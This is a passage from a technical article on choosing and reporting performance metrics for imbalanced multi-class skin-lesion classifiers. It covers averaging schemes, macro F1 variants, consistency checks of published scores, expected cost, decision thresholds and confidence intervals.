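The program that labels every image a mole has an accuracy of 66.9%. Its recall is 100% for moles and 0% for the other six classes, so its macro recall is 1/7, or 14.3%. Its specificity is 0% for moles, because it labels every other lesion a mole, but 100% for each of the other classes, because it never predicts them. Its macro specificity is therefore still 6/7, or 85.7%, and its micro specificity is 94.5%.

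Any program that ignores the image gets the same macro scores on average. If it predicts class k with probability q_k, its average recall for that class is q_k and its average specificity is 1 − q_k. The probabilities add up to one, so with K classes, macro recall is 1/K and macro specificity is (K − 1)/K. With seven classes, these baselines are 14.3% and 85.7%. The example classifier's macro recall is 61.9 points above its baseline, while its macro specificity of 96.6% is 10.9 points above.

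Specificity for a rare class can be high despite poor precision, as it was for the winner of the 2018 ISIC challenge. In the example, specificity for dermatofibroma is 99.6%, although three in ten dermatofibroma predictions are wrong. Micro specificity also shrinks differences between methods. With seven classes, an accuracy gain of two percentage points becomes a micro specificity gain of a third of a point.

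The most important specificity in the example is the 85.5% for moles. The classifier labelled 96 of the 662 other lesions as moles, including 55 melanomas and six basal cell carcinomas. A patient with one of these cancers could go home untreated. The macro average largely obscures this low specificity because it has only one seventh of the weight and the other six values are all above 96%.

The weighted average gives the mole class two thirds of the weight, so weighted specificity is 89.4%, and the program that always answers "mole" scores 33.1%. But if a paper reports "specificity" without naming the type of average, readers have no reason to expect the weighted one.

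### Two formulas for macro F1

Macro F1 has two definitions in common use. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, call them "averaged F1" and "F1 of averages":

- Averaged F1 is the mean of the class F1 scores.
- F1 of averages is the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall.

In the example, averaged F1 is 76.95% and F1 of averages is 76.97%, so the choice makes no practical difference. The scores are close because precision and recall are similar within every class. Opitz and Burst prove that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1 and can be up to 50 percentage points higher. The gap is largest when some classes have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse.

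Their extreme case has 100 images of class A and 10,100 of class B. The classifier predicts A for all 100 images of A but also for 10,000 images of B, so it is wrong on 98% of the images. Class A has a recall of 100% and a precision of 1%, and class B has a recall of 1% and a precision of 100%. Each class has an F1 score of 2%, so averaged F1 is 2%. But macro precision and macro recall are both 50.5%, so their harmonic mean is also 50.5%, which makes the classifier look right about half the time.

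Less extreme cases matter more when judging small differences. In simulated tasks with moderately unequal classes, Opitz and Burst found differences of up to two percentage points between F1 of averages and averaged F1. In one of their examples, when a classifier leans more towards one class, its F1 of averages rises from 0.50 to 0.55 but its averaged F1 falls from 0.49 to 0.48. They recommend averaged F1.

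Papers still confuse the two versions of macro F1. An overview, *Metrics for Multi-Class Classification* (2020), defines macro F1 as the harmonic mean of macro precision and macro recall. Its printed equation also has stray exponents in the denominator and, taken literally, would give 45.6% for the example. *L-VITeX* describes F1 of averages in words but prints the equation for averaged F1. Opitz found that only 23.8% of 42 overview papers for SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, gave a formula for their measure. At least one team trained and validated its system with one macro F1 and learned afterwards that the organisers had used the other.

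### Missing predictions, folds and software defaults

If a classifier never predicts a class, precision for that class is zero divided by zero. This happens most often with the rarest classes. Suppose the example classifier stopped predicting dermatofibroma and called those 23 images moles instead. If the researcher counts the undefined precision as zero, as Opitz and Burst do, macro precision falls from 77.7% to 67.6%. If the researcher leaves the class out of the average, macro precision rises to 78.9%, even though the classifier now misses every dermatofibroma. Macro recall is still defined as long as the test set contains every class, and it falls from 76.2% to 66.3%.

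Cross-validation adds another choice, because each fold has its own confusion matrix. The researcher can compute a score in each fold and take the mean, or add up the matrices and compute the score once. The two methods give the same recall for a class if every fold has the same number of images of that class, but they usually give different precision, because the number of times the classifier predicts the class varies between folds. For example, if a classifier makes 10 dermatofibroma predictions in one fold, all correct, and 32 in another, half of them correct, the mean precision is 75%, but the pooled precision is 26 / 42 = 62%.

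Kovács and Fazekas (2023), in *mlscorecheck*, call the mean of fold scores a macro average and the pooled score a micro average. So "macro" in a cross-validation table may mean an average over folds, not classes. Rahman and Bagci avoid the ambiguity by writing out the formulas for their class scores, macro F1 and balanced accuracy, reporting means over five folds, and showing the pooled matrix separately. The F1 scores for their four classes average 97.87%, which matches their headline figure.

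A similar question is whether a patient with ten photographs should count ten times or once. *Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), guidance from a large international group of experts, lists ignoring such grouping when combining scores as a common flaw.

Many of these choices come from software. The report function in scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, prints the scores for each class, then accuracy, the macro average and the weighted average. The table by Islam and Ferdouse has this layout, with a macro recall of 0.95 and a weighted recall of 0.96. An author who copies only the last line reports weighted averages, perhaps without choosing them. By default, scikit-learn counts undefined precision as zero and issues a warning. It calculates macro F1 by averaging the F1 scores of the classes. The report has no column for specificity, so authors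 have to calculate it separately, which may be one reason why published specificities are so often odd.

Even "accuracy" depends on the library. TorchMetrics, which many researchers use with PyTorch, has had two ways of requesting multi-class accuracy. By default, one returns ordinary accuracy, which is 86.6% in the example, and the other returns macro recall, which is 76.2%.

### Working out which average a table contains

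Many authors label some averages and not others. *Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* specifies macro averages for F1 and AUROC but lists sensitivity and specificity without a label. The identities above often reveal the answer:

| Pattern in the row | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Precision, recall and F1 all equal accuracy | Micro averages |
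| Recall equals accuracy to the last digit, but precision differs | Weighted averages |
| Recall differs clearly from accuracy | Macro average, or the score of one class |
| F1 is below both precision and recall | Mean of class F1 scores |
| Specificity equals 1 − (1 − accuracy) / (K − 1) | Micro specificity |

If a table has columns for accuracy, balanced accuracy and sensitivity, the sensitivity values should match either the accuracy or the balanced accuracy. If they match neither, they are probably the recall of a single class or the result of an error.

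Recall equal to accuracy is the most useful sign of weighted averaging, because it also shows that the recall column adds no information. *MelanomaNet* (2025) labels its averages as weighted, and its results show how such averages can hide weaker performance on some classes. On 3,800 test images from the ISIC 2019 data, accuracy is 85.61%, and weighted precision, recall and F1 are all above 0.85. The network recognizes 90% of the moles, which make up half of the images, but only 74.5% of the melanomas and 63.9% of the actinic keratoses. For dermatofibroma, recall is 86.1% (31 of 36 lesions found), but precision is only 62.0% because there are 19 false positives. These 36 images get less than 1% of the weight in the averages.

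The third row of the table applies to *Explainable AI framework for skin lesion imaging based cancer detection*, which reports an accuracy of 95.94%, a precision of 95.80%, a recall of 96.90% and an F1 score of 96.34% on HAM10000, without stating an averaging method. Recall is above accuracy, so it is neither a micro nor a weighted average. For all four models in the paper's table, F1 is within 0.01 points of the harmonic mean of the reported precision and recall. This is consistent with an F1 computed from averaged precision and recall, or with scores for a single class, but it proves neither, because the two macro F1 formulas can agree almost as closely, as they do in the example.

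If a paper reports results for each class, the reader can compute the averages and compare them with the paper's overall figures. The class results in *An automated framework to classify skin lesions* give a weighted precision of about 86.6% and a weighted recall of about 85.6%, while the macro averages are about 86.3% and 85.2%. The paper's overall precision of 87% and recall of 86% match the weighted averages after rounding. The 85% in its specificity column can't be an average of specificities, but it matches the macro recall, so the column may contain macro recall instead.

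The averages for that test set are close together because its classes are nearly equal in size. The difference is easier to see on an imbalanced test set. *A Deep Learning Approach for Automated Skin Lesion Diagnosis with Explainable AI* reports an accuracy of 91.15%, a macro F1 of 85.45% and a micro-averaged AUROC of 99.33% in its abstract. The three figures are labelled correctly, but they weight the classes differently, and ranking them doesn't show which aspect of the classifier is best.

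### Checking whether the scores are possible

Scores computed from counts can take only certain values. With 23 dermatofibromas, recall can be 69.6% or 73.9% but not 72%. Scores from the same confusion matrix also constrain each other. When one class is compared with the rest, accuracy is a weighted average of recall and specificity, so it must lie between them.

Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, turned this into a systematic test. If a test set has p positives and n negatives, the numbers of true positives and true negatives determine the whole two-class matrix. A program can try every pair of these numbers, compute the scores and check whether they round to the published values. If no pair fits, either the scores or the description of the experiment must be wrong. The test involves no statistical judgement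 and gives no false alarms, provided the user enters the experiment as the paper describes it.

The free Python package mlscorecheck carries out these tests. Kovács and Fazekas illustrate it with a classifier that gets 81 of 100 positives and 850 of 1,000 negatives right. Its accuracy is 0.8464, its recall is 0.81 and its F1 is 0.4894, which the package accepts as a consistent combination. The package rejects the scores if someone changes the accuracy to 0.8474 or assumes 110 positives. Six of its 17 general test functions are for multi-class problems, and it has ready-made settings for some public collections, including the 2016 ISIC challenge. Averages over folds involve too many combinations to try one by one, so the package uses integer programming, which finds whole numbers that satisfy a set of constraints.

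The test can also expose errors in the split. Fazekas and Kovács examined a paper on predicting premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus, with 38 positive and 262 negative records. The paper reported an average accuracy of 94.5% from five-fold cross-validation. None of the 918 possible ways of distributing the records over the folds could produce its scores. The scores were possible with 244 positives, the number after the original researchers had added artificial cases, as one would expect if they had oversampled before the split.

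For skin lesions, Fazekas and Kovács took the ten most cited papers from a survey. Three were unsuitable for testing, two had no inconsistencies, and three had a few that might be typing errors. The other two reported scores that could not have come from the experiments they described. In one, accuracy was higher than both sensitivity and specificity, and swapping the columns did not solve the problem. In the other, the authors had weighted the scores of two classes by size, so their "sensitivity" was accuracy and their "specificity" had no common interpretation. Other researchers have cited scores from both papers in their comparisons.

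Simple arithmetic is sometimes enough to show that reported scores are inconsistent. In *Skin Lesion Classification Based on ResNet-50 Enhanced With Adaptive Spatial Feature Fusion*, Liu, Zha and colleagues (2025) trained networks to separate benign from malignant lesions. They report an accuracy, recall and specificity of 0.8015 each for their new model on ISIC 2019 test images. Micro averaging over the two classes would make recall and specificity equal accuracy, but it would also make precision 0.8015, and the table gives 0.7705. The accuracy is also impossible for the 3,297 test images that the paper describes, because 2,642 correct predictions would give 0.8013 and 2,643 would give 0.8016. It would fit 529 correct predictions out of 660, the size of the paper's other test set.

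The main results of Liu and colleagues show how a change in averaging can look like a difference between methods. Two of their standard networks, DenseNet121 and ResNet-34, have the same accuracy, 90.606%, but recall is 87.667% for DenseNet121 and 90.361% for ResNet-34, an apparent advantage of 2.7 percentage points for ResNet-34. The accuracy, precision, recall and F1 of both networks fit exactly the same counts, 263 of 300 malignant and 335 of 360 benign images correct. On these counts, the networks performed identically, and their recalls differ only because DenseNet121's is for the malignant class alone and ResNet-34's is the macro average of both classes.

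Passing a consistency test is weak evidence that a table is correct, since it shows only that some matrix fits the scores. The test has less power when authors round heavily, and probably also when they average over many classes, because more matrices then fit. If the paper prints the class scores and class sizes, readers can avoid the second problem by testing each class separately as a two-class problem. If it prints the full matrix of counts, they can compute every score in this section, including any averages the paper omits.

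## Choosing the measures and the decision rule

One confusion matrix yields dozens of scores, and the choice of score can change which method ranks higher. Many researchers choose by habit. In *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*, Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) found that the organisers of 24% of 138 biomedical imaging competitions justified their measures by common practice. Opitz collected justifications from papers, including one as brief as "the labels are imbalanced".

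The choice of measure should depend on what the score is for. Ranking methods on a public collection requires a single measure, chosen before the results are known, because an author who computes all twelve averages from the last section and then chooses which to emphasise will usually find one that favours the new method. If the ranking needs to hold across test sets with different class proportions, macro recall is the natural choice.

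A triage tool is used only to decide whether a doctor should look at a lesion. A melanoma mislabelled as basal cell carcinoma still reaches the doctor, but one labelled as a mole may not. In the example matrix, 391 images show melanoma, basal cell carcinoma or actinic keratosis. The classifier gives 295 of them (75.4%) one of those three labels, and it gives 1,530 of the 1,612 benign lesions (94.9%) a benign label. The same predictions are 91.1% accurate when scored on these two groups and 86.6% accurate when scored on all seven classes. The main measure reported for a triage tool should be melanoma recall at a false-alarm rate that the clinic can handle.

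If the classifier will be used in a clinic where the prevalence is known, its developers can estimate outcomes for the next thousand patients. They need precision at that prevalence, or the total harm from the errors.

### The path through Metrics Reloaded

Metrics Reloaded, the guidance by Maier-Hein and colleagues, turns such considerations into a decision tree. They built it through a Delphi process, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and see the group's feedback between rounds. The process included five workshops and nine surveys between 2020 and 2022 and ended with 73 experts from 18 countries. Another 186 people responded to a public survey. In the final vote, at most 7% of the experts disagreed with any one of the ten components.

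No experiment can show which measure is best for a task, as the experts acknowledge, so the case for following the tree depends on their agreement. Two thirds of them had a purely technical background and 7% a purely clinical one.

Users first describe their problem in a "fingerprint", a list of properties such as class imbalance and whether some errors are worse than others. For multi-class image classification, the answers lead to these headline measures:

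| Situation | Headline measure |
|---|---|
| Some confusions are worse than others, and their costs are known | Expected cost |
| Some confusions are worse, but nobody can estimate the costs | Scores for each class only |
| Errors are equally serious, the test set has the target population's class proportions, and common classes may dominate | Accuracy |
| As above, but the score should compensate for imbalance | Balanced accuracy, Matthews correlation coefficient or normalised expected cost |
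| Errors are equally serious, the proportions differ from the target population's, and every class should count equally | Balanced accuracy |
| As above, but classes should count by their prevalence in the target population | Expected cost with the target prevalences |

A classifier can fail on one class without a single overall number showing it, so the experts also recommend scores for each class. If the class proportions in the test set differ from those in the target population, they suggest recall or the positive likelihood ratio, which is recall / (1 − specificity). In the example, the ratio for melanoma is 16.8, so the classifier is about 17 times as likely to apply the label "melanoma" to a melanoma as to another lesion. If the proportions match, the F score is also an option.

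The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) measures the correlation between true and predicted classes. For several classes it is

MCC = (cN − Σ p_k n_k) / √((N² − Σ p_k²)(N² − Σ n_k²))

where c is the number of correct predictions, N the number of images, and p_k and n_k the numbers of images predicted to be in class k and truly in it. Cohen's kappa has the same numerator but divides by N² − Σ p_k n_k. It expresses how far accuracy exceeds the agreement expected by chance. Both are 0.742 in the example, and both are zero for the program that labels everything a mole (for MCC by convention, since the formula gives zero divided by zero). Kappa was designed to compare two raters, neither of whom is assumed to be right. A variant, weighted kappa, allows different costs for different confusions, but the experts prefer expected cost for that purpose.

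### When the measures disagree

Under strong imbalance, reasonable measures can lead to opposite conclusions about the same classifier. Maier-Hein and colleagues describe a two-class test with 11 diseased and 10,100 healthy cases. The classifier finds 10 of the 11 diseased cases but also flags 100 healthy ones. Its balanced accuracy is 0.95, which looks nearly perfect, but its MCC is only 0.29 because just one in eleven flagged cases is diseased. Normalised expected cost divides the cost of the classifier's errors by the cost of the errors made by always predicting the same class, using whichever class gives the lower cost. If all errors cost the same, it is 9.2. By that measure the classifier is far worse than calling everyone healthy, which would cause 11 errors instead of 101.

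The experts regard MCC as the most intuitive of the three here. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) argues for expected cost instead, although Ferrer is also a co-author of Metrics Reloaded. On this view, the normalised expected cost of 9.2 reflects an unsuitable choice of costs. If a missed case is as bad as 100 false alarms, it drops to 0.18 and the classifier is clearly useful. This seems the better explanation, since MCC also balances the two kinds of error but doesn't make their relative weight explicit. *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) advises against using either MCC or the F score for any classification task.

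The objection to the F score matters when the difference between classifiers is small. Ferrer shows that when two classifiers have the same error cost, the F score is higher for the one that predicts the class of interest more often. The example classifier misses 78 melanomas and raises 69 false alarms, and its F1 is 66.4%. A classifier with 58 missed melanomas and 89 false alarms makes the same total of 147 errors, but its F1 is 69.2%. Anyone who considers a missed melanoma worse than a false alarm will prefer the second classifier, but F1 supposedly weights the two errors equally.

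MCC also changes with prevalence. In an illustration from *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023), a classifier's recall stays at 80% and its specificity at 90%, but its MCC falls from 0.70 to 0.56 when the share of malignant cases drops from 50% to 10%. Comparing MCC between papers with different test sets is therefore as unsafe as comparing precision.

### For and against macro averaging

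Macro averaging is useful because rare diseases would otherwise barely affect the score. A classifier that missed every vascular lesion and dermatofibroma would lose at most 2.5 points of accuracy, because those classes have only 51 of the 2,003 images, but up to 28.6 points of macro recall. With macro recall, benchmark designers also don't have to decide which clinic's class proportions to match.

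Critics answer that weighting classes equally also implies a judgement about costs, and an implausible one. Ferrer shows that balanced accuracy is one minus an expected cost in which each error costs 1 / (Kπ_i), where K is the number of classes and π_i is the prevalence of the true class. In the example, an error on a dermatofibroma costs 58 times as much as an error on a mole, and almost ten times as much as an error on a melanoma. A dermatologist would be unlikely to set the costs that way, since a dermatofibroma is harmless. Balanced accuracy also assigns the same cost to calling a melanoma a mole as to calling it a basal cell carcinoma.

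*Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) objects to balanced accuracy on more theoretical grounds. In decision theory, the value of an outcome must not depend on how often it occurs. Accuracy meets this requirement, but balanced accuracy does not, because the weight it gives each error depends on the class frequencies. These frequencies are constant on a fixed test set, so balanced accuracy still ranks methods consistently there. The weights change on a test set with different class frequencies.

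There is a good argument for ranking classifiers by macro recall, but it does not justify using macro recall to decide whether a classifier is fit for a clinic. Equal class weights imply an unstated judgement about how much each error matters, but so does accuracy, which counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a mole mistaken for a benign keratosis. Equal weights are at least a convention that everyone knows and no author can adjust to suit a new method.

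The other complaint is that those 51 images determine two sevenths of macro recall, which makes it noisy. Supporters reply that giving the rare classes less weight would hide the uncertainty about them without reducing it, and that the remedy is to collect more cases. They are right about the rare classes, but a paper that claims a one-point gain in macro recall still has to account for the noise. A reader should check whether the gain comes from a handful of images in the smallest classes.

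### Expected cost on the example matrix

Expected cost makes the judgement explicit. The researcher assigns a cost c_ij to predicting class j for an image of class i and computes

EC = Σ_i Σ_j c_ij π_i r_ij

where r_ij is the share of class i images that the classifier assigns to class j. Accuracy is one minus the expected cost when every error costs one.

Suppose the unit is one unnecessary biopsy. A melanoma called benign costs 20 units, a basal cell carcinoma or actinic keratosis called benign costs 5, and a confusion between malignant groups costs 1. (Here "malignant" includes the actinic keratosis class.) Mix-ups within a group cost nothing. These figures are for illustration, and a real study should get them from clinicians. The table multiplies each count in the example by its cost:

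| True group | Predicted melanoma | Predicted other malignant | Predicted benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma (223) | 145 × 0 | 7 × 1 | 71 × 20 |
| Other malignant (168) | 7 × 1 | 136 × 0 | 25 × 5 |
| Benign (1,612) | 62 × 1 | 20 × 1 | 1,530 × 0 |

The total is 1,641 units, or 0.82 per lesion, and 1,420 of them come from the 71 melanomas the classifier called benign. Labelling every lesion a melanoma would give a total of 1,780 units, so the normalised expected cost is 0.92. The classifier is 86.6% accurate, but its expected cost is only 8% lower than that of biopsying every lesion.

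The result depends heavily on the costs. If a missed melanoma costs 10 units, normalised cost is 0.52. Above about 22 units, the classifier is worse than biopsying every lesion. A fair criticism of expected cost is that nobody knows the right number and an author might choose a convenient one, though readers who have the confusion matrix can insert their own costs. Clinical studies often use a closely related measure, net benefit, and plot it over a range of plausible trade-offs instead of justifying a single one.

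The researcher can also use the formula with a clinic's prevalences in place of the test set's. If 1% of lesions are melanomas, 4% belong to the other malignant group and 95% are benign, the classifier's cost is 144 units per 1,000 lesions. The best constant answer is now "benign", with a cost of 400 units, so the normalised cost is 144/400 = 0.36. The classifier was hardly worth using on the test set's mix, but it would be valuable in this clinic, provided the shares r_ij stay the same there.

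### Taking the highest class score is a choice

All of these scores are calculated from the classifier's decisions, and most papers assign each image to the class with the highest softmax value. This rule minimises the expected harm from errors only if all errors are equally serious and the softmax values are calibrated. For example, about 10% of the images given a 10% chance of melanoma should be melanomas.

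When errors have unequal costs, the best decision for an image is the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the network gives a lesion a probability of 0.90 for mole and 0.10 for melanoma. With the costs above, calling it a mole has an expected cost of 0.10 × 20 = 2.0, while calling it a melanoma has an expected cost of 0.90 × 1 = 0.9. The better decision is melanoma, although mole is nine times as likely. For two classes, *Classifier Calibration* (2021) gives the probability threshold as the cost of a false positive divided by the combined cost of a false positive and a false negative. Here, a lesion should be called melanoma when its melanoma probability is above 1/21, or about 4.8%.

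The threshold also has to change if the class proportions in training and use differ. If a network is trained on equal numbers of melanomas and other lesions, its melanoma probabilities will be far too high for a clinic where 1% of lesions are melanomas. The formula in *Classifier Calibration* then gives a threshold of 0.99 if both errors are equally serious, and 0.83 if a missed melanoma is 20 times as serious as a false alarm.

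Given the costs that balanced accuracy implies, the best decision rule for it is to divide each class probability by the prevalence of the class and choose the class with the largest result. If a lesion has probabilities of 0.80 for mole, 0.15 for melanoma and 0.05 for dermatofibroma, dividing by the example's prevalences gives 1.2, 1.3 and 4.4. The rule therefore chooses dermatofibroma, a harmless lump, although melanoma is three times as likely as dermatofibroma. This is perhaps the clearest reason not to deploy a classifier with the decision rule that ranks best on balanced accuracy.

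### Two methods at different operating points

Each threshold gives a classifier a different balance between recall and false alarms, called an operating point. Suppose a researcher multiplies the example classifier's melanoma values by a constant before taking the highest, and as a result 20 melanomas and 60 moles move from "mole" to "melanoma". These numbers are invented, but the pattern is typical:

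| Score | Highest value | Shifted rule |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.6% | 84.6% |
| Macro recall | 76.2% | 76.9% |
| Macro precision | 77.7% | 76.2% |
| Melanoma recall | 65.0% | 74.0% |
| Melanoma precision | 67.8% | 56.1% |
| Cost per lesion | 0.82 | 0.65 |

Both columns show results from the same network, but an author could present the second as a new method that raises melanoma recall by nine points, or the first as one that raises accuracy by two points.

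Reweighting the loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, has a similar effect. Many methods for imbalanced data give more weight to examples from rare classes. The network then gives those classes higher values, so their recall tends to rise and their precision to fall. It may also learn better features for them, which would be a real improvement, but a higher macro recall doesn't show whether it has.

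To check whether a newer method's gain came from its operating point, the researcher can shift the older method's thresholds, using the validation set, and see whether it catches up. If it does, the gain came from the operating point. The researcher can also compare the two methods' melanoma recall at the same melanoma specificity. The method with the higher recall separates melanomas from other lesions better, at least at that specificity. A paper that only compares a reweighted network with an ordinary one, both under the highest-value rule, has made neither check, so the source of any gain remains unclear.

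### Threshold-free measures and recall at a fixed specificity

The AUROC is the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, so it doesn't require choosing one. A constant shift like the one above leaves the AUROC unchanged if the images stay in the same order, so the AUROC tests whether one network ranks lesions better than another. Guessing gives 0.5 at any prevalence. Maier-Hein and colleagues recommend a threshold-free measure for each class in every case, with AUROC as the default.

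AUROC can be high even when precision is low. In one of their simulations of a rare disease, AUROC is 0.95 while average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, is 0.32. Average precision drops when false alarms outnumber the true cases. Random guessing gives an average precision equal to the class's prevalence, which in the example is 11% for melanoma and 1% for dermatofibroma. Averaging it over the seven classes therefore mixes scores with very different baselines.

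*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) shows that average precision is not better than AUROC in general for imbalanced data, although many authors prefer it. Average precision can unduly favour improvements in patient groups where the disease is more common, which may widen disparities. When one classifier's curve lies entirely above the other's, AUROC and average precision rank the two classifiers the same way (*Resolving power*, 2023). When the curves cross, average precision favours the classifier that does better at low false-alarm rates. However, precision-recall curves are imprecise in small, imbalanced samples, so 23 dermatofibromas are a weak basis for one.

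Neither measure evaluates actual decisions. Both include thresholds that no clinic would use, and a multi-class classifier cannot apply the best threshold for every class at once, because it must give each image a single label. A table with only AUROC may therefore overstate how well the classifier would perform in practice.

Melanoma recall at a fixed specificity is often a better summary for triage. It suits a clinic that can examine only a limited number of false alarms, and it lets the researcher compare methods at the same specificity when their operating points would otherwise differ. At 90% specificity, there would be 178 false alarms among the 1,780 other lesions in the example test set. If missing melanomas is the main concern, the researcher can instead fix recall at 95% and report specificity.

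The threshold must come from the validation set. For systems that have to output decisions, *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* rejects measures whose threshold was set on the evaluation data, because the threshold is already fixed when the system is in use. Specificity on the test set will then be perhaps 89% or 91%, and a paper should report the achieved value next to the recall.

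### Reporting guidelines and a minimum set

Reporting guidelines focus more on transparency than on which measure to choose. Under TRIPOD+AI, the 2024 guideline for clinical prediction models, authors should name and justify their performance measures, explain how they chose any thresholds, and give confidence intervals, including for key subgroups. Authors who corrected for class imbalance should also say why and how, and whether they recalibrated the model afterwards. The 2024 update of CLAIM, the checklist for AI in medical imaging, calls for performance measures with their uncertainty and an analysis of the errors.

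STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers diagnostic accuracy studies and builds on the older STARD checklist. That checklist calls for a cross-tabulation of test results against the true diagnoses, in effect a confusion matrix, and for estimates with their statistical uncertainty. The US Food and Drug Administration's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that manufacturers report uncertainty along with performance and show results for relevant subgroups. None of these documents specifies whether to use a macro or a weighted average.

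A results table for an imbalanced multi-class problem should come with at least:

- the full confusion matrix in counts, for every method whose superiority the paper discusses;
- recall, precision and specificity for each class, with confidence intervals;
- one headline measure, chosen before testing, with the reason for it and the name of the average;
- the decision rule, any thresholds and the data used to set them;
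- AUROC for each class, plus melanoma recall at a fixed specificity if the paper mentions triage;
- expected cost at a stated prevalence, if the paper recommends clinical use.

If space is short, the confusion matrix should be the last item cut, since it has only 49 cells for seven classes and most of the other scores can be calculated from it.

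## How far one model's score depends on the test images

The classifier behind the example matrix has a macro recall of 76.2% on the 2,003 test images. Without retraining, it would score somewhat higher or lower on another 2,003 images from the same population, because some of the new lesions would be easier or harder to recognize. A confidence interval shows how large such differences tend to be. If the test were repeated many times with new images and a 95% interval computed each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true score, which is the score the classifier would get on the whole population.

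The interval doesn't include the variation between training runs, and more runs don't make it narrower. This matters for *Reliability-Centered Evaluation of Sparse Longitudinal CT Lesion-Size Forecasting with Conformal Interval Calibration* (2026), which has only 38 test cases from 26 patients. The paper uses repeated runs only to judge how stable the training is.

### The standard error of macro recall

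Take one class with n test images, and suppose the classifier would recognize a share r of all such images in the population. If the images are independent, the number it gets right follows a binomial distribution, and the variance of the measured recall is r(1 − r)/n. Each class has its own images, so the recalls vary independently and their variances add up. Macro recall is the sum of the K recalls divided by K, which divides the variance by K². The standard error, meaning the standard deviation of the score over repeated test sets, is therefore

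SE = (1/K) × √( Σ r_k(1 − r_k) / n_k )

where r_k and n_k are the recall and the number of test images of class k. Nobody knows the true recalls, so the researcher inserts the measured ones. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*, reach the same formula from the full confusion matrix.

In the example, the sum under the root is 0.0206. Its square root is 0.1435, and one seventh of that is 0.0205, so the standard error of macro recall is 2.05 percentage points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so macro recall is 76.2% ± 4.0 points. The standard error of accuracy is √(a(1 − a)/N), where a is the accuracy and N is the number of test images. Here it is 0.76 points, so accuracy is 86.6% ± 1.5 points.

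The table shows where the uncertainty in macro recall comes from. (The next subsection explains the Wilson intervals.)

| Class | Images | Recall | 95% Wilson interval | Share of the variance of macro recall | Effect of one image on macro recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mole | 1,341 | 94.0% | 92.6% to 95.2% | 0.2% | 0.01 points |
| Melanoma | 223 | 65.0% | 58.6% to 71.0% | 5.0% | 0.06 points |
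| Benign keratosis | 220 | 75.0% | 68.9% to 80.3% | 4.1% | 0.06 points |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 103 | 79.6% | 70.8% to 86.3% | 7.7% | 0.14 points |
| Actinic keratosis | 65 | 64.6% | 52.5% to 75.1% | 17.1% | 0.22 points |
| Vascular lesion | 28 | 85.7% | 68.5% to 94.3% | 21.2% | 0.51 points |
| Dermatofibroma | 23 | 69.6% | 49.1% to 84.4% | 44.7% | 0.62 points |

Dermatofibromas and vascular lesions make up 51 of the 2,003 images but account for about 66% of the variance, while the 1,341 moles account for almost none of it.

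Adding test images in the same class proportions narrows the interval slowly, because its width shrinks only with the square root of the number of test images. An interval of ± 1 point would take about 32,000 test images, more than three times the whole of HAM10000. Adding rare cases takes far fewer images. With the same recalls, 149 extra images, bringing the totals to 100 dermatofibromas and 100 vascular lesions, would narrow the interval to ± 2.8 points, about as much as doubling the entire test set would.

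### Intervals for a single class

The obvious interval for a recall r measured on n images is r ± 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n), known as the normal or Wald interval. For 16 of 23 dermatofibromas, it runs from 50.8% to 88.4%. It assumes that the binomial distribution is close to a bell curve, which is doubtful for small classes. *Calculating Sensitivity, Specificity, and Predictive Values for Correlated Eye Data* (Ying, Maguire and colleagues, 2020) advises against it when n × r × (1 − r) is below 5. That product is 4.9 for the dermatofibromas and 3.4 for the vascular lesions.

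The Wilson interval is a better choice. It contains every candidate value for the true recall that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured one, with the standard error calculated from the candidate value. Solving for the two ends gives

( r + z²/2n ± z × √( r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

with z = 1.96. For the dermatofibromas, the centre is 66.8% and the interval runs from about 49% to 84%. The classifier may therefore recognize half of all dermatofibromas or five in six.

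The two methods differ most when the classifier makes no errors. With 23 of 23 correct, the normal interval has a width of zero, as if the true recall were certainly 100%. The Wilson interval runs from 85.7% to 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such intervals by simulation in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. The paper is about language models, but the same statistics apply to any score that counts right and wrong answers. The simulation drew true accuracies at random between 0 and 1, generated small test sets and measured each method's coverage, which is how often its intervals contained the true value. With 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals had 92.5% coverage, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%. Wilson intervals stayed close to 95% even with smaller test sets. The Clopper–Pearson or "exact" interval, another common option, has at least its nominal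 coverage but is usually wider than necessary.

A study with many more negative than positive cases can have a much wider confidence interval for recall than for specificity. *Comparison of Multimodal Large Language Models and Oral and Maxillofacial Radiologists* evaluates readers of dental X-rays on 438 positive and 4,062 negative cases. For one of the radiologists, the interval is 5.3 percentage points wide for recall and 1.6 for specificity.

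### Why precision is harder

The denominator of precision, the predicted total, changes from one test set to the next, even when a stratified split fixes the class sizes, which in the example are 23 dermatofibromas and 1,980 other images. *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, which deals with two-class problems, models the true positives and false positives under fixed class sizes as two separate binomial counts, so precision depends on the sizes of both groups. The example classifier finds 16 dermatofibromas and has seven false positives, for a precision of 69.6%. With three false positives precision would be 84%, and with 12 it would be 57%.

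The precisions of different classes are also linked. If the classifier calls a melanoma a mole, that image lowers the precision only for moles. When the split fixes the number of test images in each class, no formula as simple as the one for macro recall accounts for all of this.

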